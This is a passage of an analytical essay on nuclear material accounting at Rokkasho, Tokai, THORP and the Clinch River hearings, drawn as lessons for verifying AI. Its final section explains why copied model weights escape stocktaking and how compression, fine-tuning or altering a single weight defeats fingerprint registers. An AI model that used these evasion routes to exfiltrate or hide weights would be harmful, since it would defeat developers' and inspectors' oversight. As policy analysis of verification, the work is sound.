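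The IAEA derived the figure of 1 per cent from operating experience in the 1970s and treats it as a benchmark for normal operation. It keeps a separate set of targets for individual measurements, which it does update. The unchanged benchmark may therefore not be the sign of stagnation that Lyman saw when the IAEA gave the same value in 2001. The value also appeared in the agency's 2022 glossary. A better guide is a 2006 assessment by Shirley Johnson, who once led the IAEA's safeguards project for Rokkasho. According to Kuperman and colleagues, she acknowledged that even an overall error of 0.7 to 0.8 per cent would leave the system far short of detecting a loss of 8 kg. At 0.7 per cent, the detectable loss would be about 184 kg.

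To detect 8 kg in an annual balance, the plant would need a σ of about 2.4 kg, or 0.03 per cent of 8 tonnes. The Office of Technology Assessment put the errors of many measurement techniques at a few tenths of a per cent at best. It also cited an analysis of THORP, a larger British plant, which predicted a σ of 6.7 kg if the operator first washed out the equipment thoroughly. Even with that σ, a loss of 22 kg, nearly three bombs' worth, would go undetected 5 per cent of the time. The analysis described its figures as design targets that the plant might not reach. At Clinch River, the argument over safeguards also depended partly on error figures for unbuilt plants.

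### Tokai, Cadarache and Sellafield

In January 2003, Japan's science ministry announced that the reprocessing plant at Tokai had produced 206 kg less plutonium than it should have since it opened in 1977. The ministry ruled out theft, as The Japan Times reported in *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003). The shortfall was about 3 per cent of the plutonium that had entered the plant. It was the difference between the estimated amount of plutonium in the spent fuel and the amount that the plant had separated and measured.

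About two months later, the ministry cut the shortfall to 59 kg and blamed a computational error for the original figure, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). Lyman reports that officials accounted for the other 147 kg by saying that some 106 kg had gone out with the highly radioactive liquid waste, 12 kg was stuck in the hulls (the chopped-up metal tubes that had held the fuel), and 29 kg had decayed into americium-241, a different element. He doubts that anyone could know the waste figures so precisely, since plutonium in hulls and sludge is among the hardest to measure.

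The IAEA said that Japan had measured its past waste transfers inadequately, and that it expected the corrected figures to match its own data. According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the agency "remains confident" that nobody had diverted any plutonium. In 1996, nineteen years after the plant opened, the agency and Japan had agreed on random sampling of the liquid waste. There is no sign that Japan diverted anything, but the agency's confidence could not have come from the plant's accounts alone, which for years had been wrong by many bombs' worth of plutonium.

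The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility, which opened on the same site in 1988, had a different problem. It mixed plutonium oxide with uranium oxide to make reactor fuel, and its workers handled the powder in gloveboxes, which are sealed cabinets with built-in gloves. Powder settled in corners, cracks and pores, leaving a residue that safeguards specialists call hold-up. By 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kg.

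The operator had worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory on instruments that could measure the hold-up without opening the gloveboxes, but the instruments had an overall error of about 15 per cent. On 69 kg that is about 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity (8 kg). Even if all the missing plutonium was in the gloveboxes, the IAEA could not rule out that 8 kg of it was somewhere else. It asked the operator to cut the gloveboxes open, and the operator refused.

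The Nuclear Control Institute made the dispute public in May 1994. *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), published by WISE, an anti-nuclear information service in Amsterdam, reports that officials then confirmed the plutonium had collected as dust in 17 gloveboxes. The operator shut the plant and spent $100 million cleaning out the old gloveboxes and installing new ones. In November 1996, more than two years after the dispute became public, it had accounted for enough of the plutonium to announce that the MUF was below 10 kg.

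Uncertainty about hold-up can persist after a plant closes. When a French fuel plant at Cadarache closed in 2004, its operator, Areva, estimated that about 8 kg of plutonium remained in the gloveboxes. According to Kuperman and colleagues, workers had already recovered 22 kg two weeks into the clean-up, and the French Atomic Energy Commission expected the total to reach as much as 39 kg.

The most instructive failure happened at THORP, the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield in north-west England. A pipe there carried dissolved spent fuel to an accountancy tank, where the operator first measured the plutonium entering the process. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed*, the pipe cracked and started leaking onto the floor of a shielded cell some time before 28 August 2004. It broke completely in January 2005. The operator found the leak on 20 April, more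 than seven months after it started.

By then 83,000 litres had escaped. World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence* gives the regulator's figures for the liquid's contents, 22 tonnes of uranium and about 160 kg (20 significant quantities) of plutonium. Lyman, who wrote within months of the discovery, gives 190 kg of plutonium. The liquid had stayed inside the steel-lined cell.

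Material accounting eventually revealed the leak. In March 2005 the company's safeguards department noticed that the accountancy tanks were receiving less plutonium than expected from the reactor operators' figures for the fuel. No one had acted on any alarm from the safety instruments, several of which were faulty. Nuclear Engineering International reported that, according to the company's board of inquiry, more than a month passed between the first clear signals and the shutdown, and staff might have recognised the problem seven months earlier if they had questioned odd results and followed the sampling procedures.

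Kuperman and colleagues compare the delay with the IAEA's one-month goal for separated plutonium. That goal is too strict here because the leaked liquid still contained the fission products, and the goal for plutonium in that state was three months. The operator missed the three-month goal as well.

European inspectors also had access to THORP's data and missed the leak. Four years earlier, they and the company had described the plant's near-real-time accounting, in which the operator closes the balance every few days or weeks, as "fully operational". Lyman calls the claim a bluff, which may be unfair because the leak was upstream of the accountancy tank. The plutonium was gone before anyone had entered it in the books for the chemical process, so frequent balances of that process would have looked normal. The only clue was the difference between the reactor operators' estimates and the tank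 measurements, the same comparison that had come out 206 kg short at Tokai. Someone diverting liquid before the tank would be exploiting the weakest part of the accounts.

### Near-real-time accounting

Much of the error in an annual balance comes from the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between stocktakings, which shorter periods reduce. If the 800-tonne plant ran for 50 weeks a year, it would handle 160 kg of plutonium a week. With an error of 1 per cent, or 1.6 kg, inspectors could expect to detect a sudden loss of about 5 kg. Miller showed that weekly balances could in principle detect the abrupt diversion of 8 kg.

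A full stocktaking takes about a week, so no plant can do one every week. Near-real-time accounting relies instead on measuring the plutonium while the plant is running. Instruments in the tanks record volumes, and the operator analyses samples and enters the results in a computer. At THORP, as much as 600 kg of plutonium might be in the process at once. More than 80 per cent of it could be in the large tanks, where it is fairly easy to measure, but staff have to estimate the contents of some other vessels from computer models of the chemistry.

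These running inventories also have measurement errors. If the operator could measure the plutonium in process to within 2 kg, the design target for THORP, including the errors at the start and end of the week would raise the weekly σ from 1.6 kg to about 3.2 kg. The detectable loss would be just under 11 kg, which is far less than 264 kg but still more than one significant quantity.

Protracted diversion is harder to spot. Removing 160 g a week would yield 8 kg in a year without producing a suspicious weekly result. To catch this, inspectors add up the MUFs from week to week. The size of the loss they can detect depends on the kind of error. If each week's error were independent, the errors in the flow would partly cancel, and σ for the year would be about 12 kg, giving a detectable loss of about 38 kg. If the whole error came from an instrument that was always 1 per cent out, nothing would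 cancel and σ would be back at 80 kg. Real plants fall between these two cases.

Inspectors can check the weekly figures for a pattern using sequential tests, which re-examine the series each time a new result arrives. If nothing is missing, the running total of the MUFs tends to drift from zero by an amount that grows only with the square root of the number of balances. A steady loss makes it climb faster. Page's test, one of the best known, compares the slope of the running total with what chance would produce, and gives recent results more weight than old ones. No single test is best at detecting both sudden and gradual diversion, and running several at once increases the number of false alarms.

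Inspectors can handle systematic errors separately by recording a long series of balances before a plant starts regular work, in conditions where they are sure nobody is diverting anything. Any steady drift must then come from the instruments or from plutonium sticking to the equipment, and inspectors can allow for it afterwards. An operator that planned to divert plutonium could spoil this baseline by adding and removing material at random during the calibration, which would make the normal scatter look larger than it was. The IAEA's answer was to compare the scatter with that of similar plants elsewhere, but few such plants exist and most have unique designs.

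Estimates of the smallest loss these methods can detect vary. Some safeguards experts thought in the 1990s that inspectors could detect a sudden loss of 8 kg even at an 800-tonne plant. The Office of Technology Assessment cites a 1985 study that put the limit at about 17 kg for abrupt diversion and 24 kg for gradual diversion, and another that put it at 15 to 30 kg. These figures are roughly a tenth of Miller's. They come from calculations and from experience at small plants, and they depend on instruments performing as their designers expected. Kuperman and colleagues report that the system that measures plutonium inside the process equipment at Rokkasho had a total uncertainty of 6 per cent.

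### Process monitoring and resident inspectors at Rokkasho

The designers of Rokkasho's safeguards added ways to check that the plant was operating as its owner had declared, because they did not expect accounting to be sufficient. Process monitoring records the level of liquid in the tanks and every transfer between them. It helps detect diversion because plutonium in a reprocessing plant is mostly dilute. To obtain 8 kg, a diverter would have to draw off about 4,000 litres of solution from the dissolver, or about 800 litres at the last stage of extraction. A 4,000-litre shortfall in a tank is easy to notice, even if nobody can measure the tank's plutonium to within 1 per cent. The method is weaker near the end of the process, where 30 to 40 litres of the concentrated product would be enough.

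A diverter would also need a way to get the liquid out. Inspectors therefore examined the plant during construction, before radiation made much of it inaccessible, and compared it with the drawings. In a large plant, more than a thousand pipes and cables pass through the shielding. IAEA experts accept that these checks can never completely rule out a hidden pipe.

Inspectors stay on site while the plant is running, so they can watch staff take a sample, confirm that it came from the right tank, and learn how the plant normally behaves. To save money, the IAEA shares an on-site laboratory with the operator, which Kuperman and colleagues point out creates an opportunity for tampering. In a 2009 report, Johnson proposed adding short-notice random inspections because the accounts alone would leave an uncertainty of 80 kg. Seals and cameras help mainly where spent fuel arrives and where cans of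 oxide leave, and much less among the pipes and tanks between.

These measures make the critics' figure of 30 or more undetected bombs too pessimistic for the whole system. To remove 246 kg from Rokkasho, Japan would have to hide the loss in the accounts and also falsify tank levels, mislead the resident inspectors and use a pipe they had never found. But nobody can say how likely inspectors would be to catch this. The 95 per cent in Miller's calculation follows from known measurement errors, and there is no equivalent figure for a hidden pipe or a falsified instrument reading. Process monitoring also gives little protection against the kind of loss that built up at Tokai and Cadarache, where the plutonium was in waste or stuck to equipment.

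CNIC's *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)* also points out that a MUF below 8 kg each year may exceed that amount when added up over several years. The Japanese government replied, correctly, that material balances are not the only safeguard, but the other measures work best against a single event. A camera or a tank gauge may catch someone draining a vessel, but when a discrepancy has accumulated over ten years, inspectors have no recent event to investigate.

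No one yet knows how well the full system works at commercial scale, because Rokkasho has been delayed for decades. In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment expected it to be in full operation by about 2005. In 2014 the planned start date was 2016. In August 2024 its owner, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, postponed completion again, to the financial year ending in March 2027. The plant separated some plutonium in test runs in the 2000s, so inspectors have experience with the instruments but not with years of full production.

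Rokkasho is also an unusually favourable place for safeguards. The IAEA had more than a decade to plan them, and Japan let inspectors install their equipment during construction. The team that designed the system named "the open and full cooperation between all parties" as the most important factor in its success. A state that meant to divert plutonium would have reason to cooperate less. It could, for instance, cite commercial secrecy to keep inspectors away from part of the process, as honest operators have also done.

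## What the Clinch River hearings showed

The Clinch River breeder reactor was a planned power station at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that would have run on plutonium fuel and made more plutonium. In November 1982, lawyers for its opponents questioned US officials under oath about the smallest plutonium theft that the accounts would reveal. The officials were defending the safeguards, so their admissions carry more weight than the opponents' criticisms.

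The Clinch River hearings were part of a US licensing case and concerned theft, not IAEA inspection. The reactor and the plant that would have reprocessed its spent fuel were never built, so every figure in the case is a forecast.

### From the application to the hearing

The sponsors applied for a construction permit on 11 October 1974. A few months later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the licensing of civilian reactors, including this application, from the Atomic Energy Commission. *NRC Staff's Proposed Opinion and Findings of Fact on LWA-1 Matters* (Swanson, Jones and Mizuno, 1983) gives the history of the case. Swanson, Jones and Mizuno were lawyers for the NRC's staff, the officials who review an application and then argue for their conclusions before a panel of judges, so their summary of the evidence is written to support the staff's case.

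By 1982 the applicants were the US Department of Energy, the Tennessee Valley Authority (a federally owned electricity company) and the Project Management Corporation, which ran the project. They planned a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, with an output of about 350 megawatts. Two American environmental groups, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and the Sierra Club, had joined the case in 1975 as intervenors, which entitled them to present witnesses and cross-examine the other side's.

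President Carter feared that commercial use of plutonium would help more countries acquire nuclear weapons, and in April 1977 his administration postponed the reactor indefinitely. The hearings stopped within days. President Reagan revived the project, and in January 1982 the applicants asked the Licensing Board, the three-judge panel in charge of the case, to start again. They wanted a limited work authorization, a permit to prepare the site before the NRC decided on the reactor itself. The Board took evidence on safeguards at Oak Ridge in the week of 16 November 1982 and heard closing arguments on them in Bethesda, Maryland, on 4 January 1983.

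### What the Board had to decide

The intervenors based their complaint about safeguards on the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of the projects they approve. *NRC Staff Testimony* (Dube, Hurt and colleagues, 1982) quotes the complaint in full. The intervenors asserted that small quantities of plutonium can be made into a bomb or a device for scattering the metal, that the reactor and its supporting plants would hold a lot of plutonium in an easily usable form, and that the applicants had not properly analysed theft, terrorism or sabotage.

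The Board therefore had to decide whether the agencies had taken a "hard look" at the risks, as the courts describe the duty under the Act, rather than whether the safeguards would work. NRC regulations demand "high assurance" that a plant will not endanger the public, but Swanson and colleagues, relying heavily on this distinction, argued that nobody had to show this until the applicants sought an operating licence. They also cited a 1972 appeal ruling that agencies may follow a "rule of reason" and need not conduct a "crystal ball" inquiry.

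The staff conceded that a successful theft would have unacceptable consequences, so they examined whether the safeguards made success unlikely. They asked whether the proposed systems could deter a theft, whether they were likely to detect one, and whether there was reasonable assurance that an attempt would fail. They reviewed only the general design and left equipment specifications and operating procedures for later.

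The plants that made, used and reprocessed the fuel would have handled a little over 1,000 kg of plutonium a year. That is about 500 times the formula quantity, the 2 kg at which the strictest US protection rules apply. The staff assumed that a small group with the right skills could make a crude nuclear explosive from 2 kg, an estimate from the Department of Energy and its contractors.

Only the reactor needed an NRC licence. The Department of Energy would own the reprocessing plant and the fuel production line, then under construction at Hanford in Washington State, and would apply its own safeguards rules to both. In their earlier review, published in 1977, the staff had assumed that the NRC would license all of these plants.

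The reactor was easier to safeguard than the reprocessing of its fuel. Fresh fuel would arrive in containers weighing 3,000 pounds (about 1,400 kg), and operators would store the assemblies in molten sodium at more than 200 °C, where only remote-controlled machinery could reach them. Each assembly weighed over 180 kg and would stay in one piece while at the plant, so staff could account for the fuel by counting assemblies. The planned Developmental Reprocessing Plant, however, would handle the plutonium in bulk form. In his closing argument, Eldon Greenberg, a lawyer for the intervenors, called reprocessing the project's "Achilles heel," according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Official Transcript of Proceedings* (1983).

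### Was theft a real threat?

Thomas Cochran, the NRDC physicist who later campaigned against the IAEA's 8 kg figure, was the intervenors' witness on safeguards. He listed incidents that he regarded as evidence of a serious threat. In his closing argument, George Edgar, the lawyer for the Project Management Corporation, tried to discount each one.

The oldest case was the loss of highly enriched uranium in the early 1960s from a plant at Apollo, Pennsylvania, owned by the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC). Edgar said the evidence did not show whether this was a theft, a diversion or merely material unaccounted for in the statistical sense, and that safeguards hardly existed at the time. He was right that the case revealed little about security in 1982. But an accounting system exists to tell a theft from a measurement error, and some twenty years later nobody could do so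 for Apollo. Some US officials suspected that the uranium had gone to Israel, but nobody has proved it.

The other incidents were weaker evidence. Someone may have stolen uranium from a General Electric plant in North Carolina, but only low-enriched uranium. Workers at the Surry power station in Virginia damaged some fresh fuel. Attackers sabotaged parts for an Iraqi reactor at a French factory and struck reactors under construction in Spain and France. Cochran conceded under cross-examination that none of these cases involved material as closely guarded as Clinch River's would be.

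The staff pointed instead to the clean record of other reactors. About ten others in the US used fuel containing plutonium, and a staff witness who had reviewed one of them knew of no theft or sabotage there. This is only weak evidence of safety. If ten sites had each gone five years without a theft, we could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the annual risk at each site was below about 6 per cent. At 6 per cent, a theft would still occur somewhere about every two years. Reactors also keep their plutonium in countable assemblies, so their record is a poor guide to the risk at a reprocessing plant.

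Greenberg answered that the details of past attacks did not matter. He wanted to establish only that people attack nuclear sites, and that a prominent project that handled a tonne of plutonium a year would be an attractive target. The staff had already partly accepted this. Because nuclear thefts were so rare, they had based their picture of a likely attacker mainly on crimes against other valuable or dangerous targets.

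### Accounts and guards

NRDC's main technical argument was that material accounting could not reliably reveal a theft, and Cochran cited an IAEA report on the uncertainty in what accounting could achieve. Edgar replied that nobody had ever meant accounting to stand alone. Guards, locks and alarms would stop most thieves, regular stocktaking would check that nothing had gone missing, and new near-real-time systems would detect a loss within hours. He argued that the Board had to judge all these measures together.

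Cochran agreed on the witness stand that accounting and physical security belonged together, a point Swanson and colleagues emphasized in their proposed findings. They argued that the IAEA evaluates accounting without considering guards, so its doubts were not evidence that the Clinch River plants would fall short.

The reply is reasonable for theft, because the company and the government both want to keep the plutonium, and a thief has to get past the guards as well as avoid detection in the accounts. But guards do not reduce measurement errors, so the IAEA's doubts about accounting were still sound. The reply also does not apply to diversion, because a state that diverts plutonium commands the guards. International inspectors therefore have to disregard the guards, as would an AI inspectorate checking on governments.

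Combining guards with material accounts helps more when the two fail for different reasons. If guards stop nine thefts in ten, the accounts reveal nine in ten, and their failures are unrelated, one theft in a hundred escapes both. That share could be close to one in ten if a dishonest employee knows how to carry material past the monitors at the gate and how to alter a sample result. The staff's proposed findings on safeguards give a probability of detection for the accounts but none for the guards, so the Board could not calculate the combined probability.

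Edgar's claim about detection within hours also lacked enough support. The near-real-time systems were still under development, and a staff witness confirmed that NRC regulations did not require them. Later experience with such systems has been mixed. THORP had one, but a leak there still went unnoticed for months.

### Six hundred grams

Robert Dube, who led the panel of staff witnesses, testified that an accounting system like the one proposed for the reprocessing plant could detect the theft of as little as 0.6 kg of plutonium with 90 per cent probability. That is less than a third of the formula quantity, and Swanson and colleagues included the figure in their proposed findings without qualification.

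The figure counted only Clinch River's own fuel, but the reprocessing plant would also have handled fuel from elsewhere. In his closing argument, Greenberg reminded the Board that the staff had conceded that, for the plant's whole throughput, there was no assurance at that stage that the accounts could reliably detect the theft of 2 kg.

The reason is that the detectable loss grows with the plant's throughput, with its square root if the measurement errors are random and in direct proportion if they are systematic. Where Clinch River's fuel makes up a share *f* of the total, the figure for the whole plant is

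- 0.6 kg ÷ √*f* if the errors are random
- 0.6 kg ÷ *f* if they are systematic

If, for illustration, Clinch River supplied 8 per cent of the plant's fuel by weight of uranium and plutonium, the detectable loss for the whole plant would be about 2.1 kg with random errors and 7.5 kg with systematic ones.

| Clinch River's share of the plant's throughput | Detectable loss, random errors | Detectable loss, systematic errors |
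|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2.1 kg | 7.5 kg |
| 9% | 2.0 kg | 6.7 kg |
| 20% | 1.3 kg | 3.0 kg |
| 30% | 1.1 kg | 2.0 kg |

A real plant would fall somewhere between the last two columns. Clinch River's share of the plutonium is the uncertain part of the illustration. Breeder fuel contains far more plutonium per tonne than ordinary reactor fuel, so if the rest of the plant's work was ordinary spent fuel, that share would be well above 8 per cent and the whole-plant figures would be lower. The staff's concession about 2 kg suggests that the share was small enough to matter.

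Counting only Clinch River's fuel made some sense in an environmental review of one reactor, since the other customers' plutonium would have been there anyway. It doesn't make sense for assessing the risk of theft, because a thief could take plutonium from any tank, regardless of whose fuel it came from. The operator could have processed Clinch River's fuel separately and closed the accounts before and after. The 0.6 kg would then have been a fair figure for those weeks, but not for the rest of the year. Inspectors at a data centre could make the same mistake if they calculated their margin of error from one customer's declared computing and ignored everything else that ran there.

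Even for Clinch River's own fuel, 0.6 kg cannot be the result of an annual stocktaking. The staff's finding gives no accounting period or false alarm rate, but with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, detecting a loss of 0.6 kg nine times in ten requires a standard deviation of about 0.2 kg. A weekly balance with the IAEA's benchmark error of 1 per cent would roughly achieve this, since Clinch River's 1,000 kg a year comes to 20 kg a week over 50 weeks. Over a full year, a 1 per cent error would be 10 kg, and the loss detectable with 90 per cent probability would be about 29 kg.

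A thief who took 40 g a week would have 2 kg after 50 weeks. In any one week the chance of an alarm would be about 7 per cent, against 5 per cent if nothing was missing. Adding up the weekly results would give inspectors roughly a 40 per cent chance of noticing by the end of the year if the measurement errors were random, but the chance would stay at about 7 per cent if they were systematic.

Stolen plutonium could also kill without a bomb, since it is very dangerous to inhale. On 17 November, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Official Transcript of Proceedings* (1982), the staff witness John Hockert estimated that scattering tens to hundreds of grams in a crowd could cause tens to perhaps thousands of cancer deaths some 15 years later. Dube and colleagues had argued that safeguards good enough to prevent the theft of a bomb's worth would also protect against dispersal, and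 that dispersal would do orders of magnitude less harm than a nuclear explosion. The argument works for guards and locks but not for material accounting, because on the staff's own figures a thief who took 200 g at once would have had about a one in four chance of setting off an alarm.

### Gaps in the accounting

Some of the weaknesses exposed at the hearing were in the accounting itself, so changing the hearing's rules would not have removed them. The most basic was that errors grew with the plant's throughput.

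Nobody had set a standard for the reprocessing plant to meet. The plant existed only as a conceptual design, and Greenberg told the Board that the applicants had not yet quantified their goals for inventory differences (MUF) or for the errors in them. Without a target for the error, nobody can say how small a loss the plant ought to detect, or later show that it has failed. The 0.6 kg was therefore what a system of that kind might achieve, and the applicants had not promised it.

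The applicants could have set provisional goals, although an unbuilt plant has no measured results and they could reasonably say that they would set the goals as the design matured. THORP's designers had a target for the error in its annual balance, so critics could later argue about whether the plant would reach it, whereas critics of Clinch River had no definite goal to dispute.

The measurement methods were also unproven at full scale. Swanson and colleagues were reassured on the whole because staff witnesses had identified only one area where the system still needed research. Greenberg stressed that the system as a whole had not been shown to work, that the research might fail or lose its budget, and that the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, had criticised the Department of Energy's programme of safeguards research. Both views could be right, because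 one unsolved problem is enough to spoil a material balance if it affects a large stream, as the plutonium in hulls and liquid waste did at Tokai.

The department might also have used one of three alternatives to the Developmental Reprocessing Plant that the applicants named, which Edgar said it could easily upgrade. According to Greenberg, the staff admitted that it was uncertain what accounting at those plants could achieve. He called the developmental plant the applicants' best case, which would make the 0.6 kg a best case too.

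### Gaps in the hearing

Other weaknesses came from what was excluded from the hearing. The largest was the staff's reliance on the Department of Energy. The staff compared the department's safeguards orders with the NRC's regulations, judged them equivalent, and concluded that the department's plants would be about as safe as licensed ones. Greenberg objected that the staff had compared rules, not risks. He said they had not looked at the department's plants in detail or at the General Accounting Office's criticisms of them. They had also accepted the department's figures for measurement errors.

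The staff checked the cost of the safeguards more thoroughly than the measurement errors. They paid Battelle's Pacific Northwest laboratory for an independent cost estimate, and in all but one case it came within 10 to 50 per cent of the department's figure. The applicants put the initial cost of safeguards at $3.8 million for the $3.2 billion reactor and $4 million for reprocessing. A similar independent check on the measurement errors would have been far more useful to the Board.

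Greenberg also questioned whether the department would follow its own orders, which were general, did not require the best available technology, and left final decisions to local offices. What the plants got would depend on who argued best for a share of the budget. Edgar replied that the department was bound by its orders and that predicting its budgets was the kind of crystal-ball inquiry the courts had ruled out. His legal case was strong, but the department was an applicant, owned the plants and wrote the rules for them, and nobody outside it would check the result. Under INFCIRC/153, by contrast, the IAEA must verify a state's figures for itself.

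The hearing also left out foreign governments. On 17 November Greenberg turned to a passage in the staff's environmental statement about the spread of nuclear weapons and asked whether the reactor might affect it. Edgar objected that the Commission had decided in August 1976 to leave such questions to the government's review of the whole breeder programme. The staff's lawyer said the passage only answered a comment from the California Energy Commission. Edgar read out another passage that limited the staff's review to "sub-national theft, diversion and sabotage", where diversion meant removal by insiders or other private persons, not by a government.

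The Board upheld the objection. It observed that the Carter administration had been much concerned with proliferation and that attitudes seemed to have changed since. The concern that had stopped the project in 1977 was therefore excluded from the hearing when the project was revived. Nobody had to consider whether a country that copied the American breeder might take weapons plutonium from its fuel plants, or whether inspectors would notice.

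That limits what the case can show about international safeguards. The Clinch River hearing considered theft by an outsider or a dishonest employee from an operator that wanted its books to be right. If the staff could not promise to detect a theft of 2 kg under those conditions, detection would be even harder if the owner were trying to hide the loss. In that respect, the case understates the difficulty that an IAEA for AI would face.

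NRDC argued that a theft of plutonium could lead to searches without warrants and other restrictions on ordinary people's civil liberties, and that nobody had counted this harm in assessing the project. Edgar called this speculation that officials would break the law. Greenberg answered that he meant restrictions the law would allow.

### The decision, the end of the project and a later dispute

On 28 February 1983, the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board (ASLB) considered eight groups of disputed issues and concluded that the NRC should issue the limited work authorization. *February 28, 1983 ASLB Partial Initial Decision* (Zerbe, 1983) summarised the ruling for the NRC's commissioners.

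The intervenors, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Sierra Club, appealed in March. Their *Exceptions to the ASLB Partial Initial Decision* (1983) lists seven errors on safeguards. They said the Board gave significant weight to testimony that the applicants had committed themselves to the Department of Energy's orders, and found no evidence that the department might fail to enforce them. They also said the Board had not addressed the consequence of Edgar's own argument. If neither the accounts nor the guards were effective independently, they argued, the Board could not conclude that the two together gave high assurance of detecting the theft of a formula quantity.

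This last complaint is only partly convincing. Two imperfect barriers can together provide good protection, and a bank's audit does not have to stop robberies. But somebody has to show that the combination is good enough, and the staff's review was not detailed enough to do that.

No higher body ever ruled on the point. The NRC issued the authorization on 19 May 1983, and an appeal board heard oral argument in September. The Licensing Board had finished its hearings on the construction permit and was writing that decision when the Senate voted against further funding, as the Licensing Board recalled in a later order kept by the NRC. *Review of ALAB-755* (Fitzgerald, 1983), a memorandum by an NRC lawyer, reports that the intervenors asked the appeal board to end the case once no more money was coming from Congress. On 15 December the appeal board vacated the February decision as moot, which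 cancelled its legal effect without deciding whether it had been right. The applicants withdrew their application on 12 October 1984, according to the NRC's *Revocation of Limited Work Authorization and Withdrawal of Application for Construction Permit*.

A similar dispute arose thirty years later over a plant the Department of Energy was building at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina to turn surplus weapons plutonium into mixed-oxide (MOX) reactor fuel. NRC rules require such a plant to check regularly that its containers of plutonium are where the records place them, and to resolve alarms quickly. The contractor planned to rely heavily on the plant's computer systems for this. Several public-interest groups, with Edwin Lyman as their expert, objected that computer records could not replace looking at the containers, because anyone who altered the records could hide a theft. The objection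 matters for AI, where nearly all the records an inspector might examine would be computer logs under the operator's control. A licensing board ruled for the contractor in 2014, and the Commission upheld the ruling in 2015. The department cancelled the unfinished plant in 2018, before its accounting system had tracked any plutonium.

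## Whether model weights can be accounted for at all

Accounting for plutonium is imprecise, but it relies on the fact that plutonium removed from a plant is no longer there. Someone can steal model weights by copying them, which leaves the original files in place, so accounting for weights may be impossible in principle.

1. Accounting reveals a loss because whatever someone takes from one place is missing there.
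2. Copying a file leaves the original intact.
3. A thief who wants a model needs only a copy.

If all three hold, a perfect inventory of weights shows no discrepancy after a theft. Suppose a developer starts the month with three authorised copies of a model, makes and deletes none, and counts three at the end. The material balance is 3 + 0 − 0 − 3, so the MUF is zero, even if a hacker copied the file the night before. The theft of 8 kg of plutonium makes an alarm very slightly more likely even at a large reprocessing plant, whereas a theft of weights does not change the chance of an alarm at all. The same is true of diversion, where the developer itself copies the model to an undeclared site.

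### How far the argument holds

The total amount of nuclear material is fixed, apart from radioactive decay and production in reactors, which operators can calculate. An inspector who finds all 200 kg in the store therefore knows that none of it is anywhere else. But finding all three recorded copies of a model does not show whether other copies exist. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses the nuclear analogy in several other ways, but says there are "no obvious parallels in nuclear proliferation to the release of model weights".

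A cheat can replace a countable object with a dummy. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes the usual remedy, an identifier that is hard to counterfeit. Several US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties used serial numbers to help detect diverted missiles, and the IAEA uses them to track fuel assemblies.

The closest equivalent to a missile's serial number for a file is a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, a short number that a standard formula computes from the file's contents. The widely used SHA-256 formula produces a 256-bit number for a file of any length, and in practice no two different files share one. An inspector with a register of fingerprints could confirm that the file on a server is the model the developer declared. But while a serial number belongs to one missile, every copy of a file has the same fingerprint, so the register can't show how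 many copies exist.

The second premise holds for ordinary computers, but engineers could partly change that. Chips can be built to decrypt weights only internally and never release them in readable form. This would tie the weights to physical objects, which inspectors can count. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, proposes such hardware-enforced protection, but explains that even the most advanced current versions depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. The premise therefore stands for now, except that a computer can record the act of copying, even though copying removes nothing.

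The third premise is nearly always true. A thief may also need a decryption key and rented chips, but can make any number of copies from one complete copy, so protecting most of the copies achieves little. If a thief steals 1 per cent of a plutonium store, the other 99 per cent is still secure, but a thief who steals one of a developer's 100 copies has the whole model.

The argument therefore implies that a stocktake would not reveal the theft of model weights. Records of copying and access might still do so, and investigators might be able to trace a stolen model once it turned up.

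### Copies, descendants and imitations

Whether a stolen model can be traced depends on what the thief has done to it. The table shows what an inspector could learn by comparing a suspect file with a register of fingerprints.

| Suspect model | Match with the register? | Other evidence of its origin |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Yes, once someone finds the file | None needed |
| Compressed copy | No | Similar weights, or a hidden mark in them |
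| Fine-tuned descendant | No | The same, but weaker after heavy retraining |
| Model distilled from another's outputs | No | The original developer's customer records |
| Public model | Yes, if unaltered | None needed, but a match is not evidence of theft |

The register is easy to defeat even for an exact copy. Changing a single weight out of a trillion, or saving the same weights in another file format, produces a completely different fingerprint and has no noticeable effect on the model. The register would catch a careless thief or confirm that a file posted online was genuine, but it could not support a search of a hostile data centre.

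Comparing the weights themselves would be more robust, since a lightly altered copy still has nearly the same numbers in nearly the same places. But the inspector would need the original weights or a summary of them, and developers would be reluctant to hand over either.

Compression changes every byte of the file. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that a stolen copy could be 16 to 100 times smaller than the original with little loss of quality after some retraining, and that a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights, could still help to trace it. Something similar happened in January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a compressed model online and people noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral, a French developer. Mistral's chief executive then confirmed that an employee of a customer had leaked a compressed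 and watermarked version of an older model, which no fingerprint of the original file would have matched.

Honest developers compress their models too, because smaller versions are cheaper to run, and they save many intermediate copies during training. A complete register would need an entry for every version of every model, which is tedious work that computers do well.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller body of data, slightly shifts many or all of a model's weights. The resulting model, or descendant, may also have lost the original's safeguards, so it can be more dangerous. An honest developer can record which model each new one came from. When the holder is dishonest, part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as the same model. A model that has had an extra day of training is plainly the same model with a few changes, but developers can also continue training for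 months or average the weights of two models. Nothing in the weights marks the point at which a descendant becomes a new model, so any agreement would have to define it.

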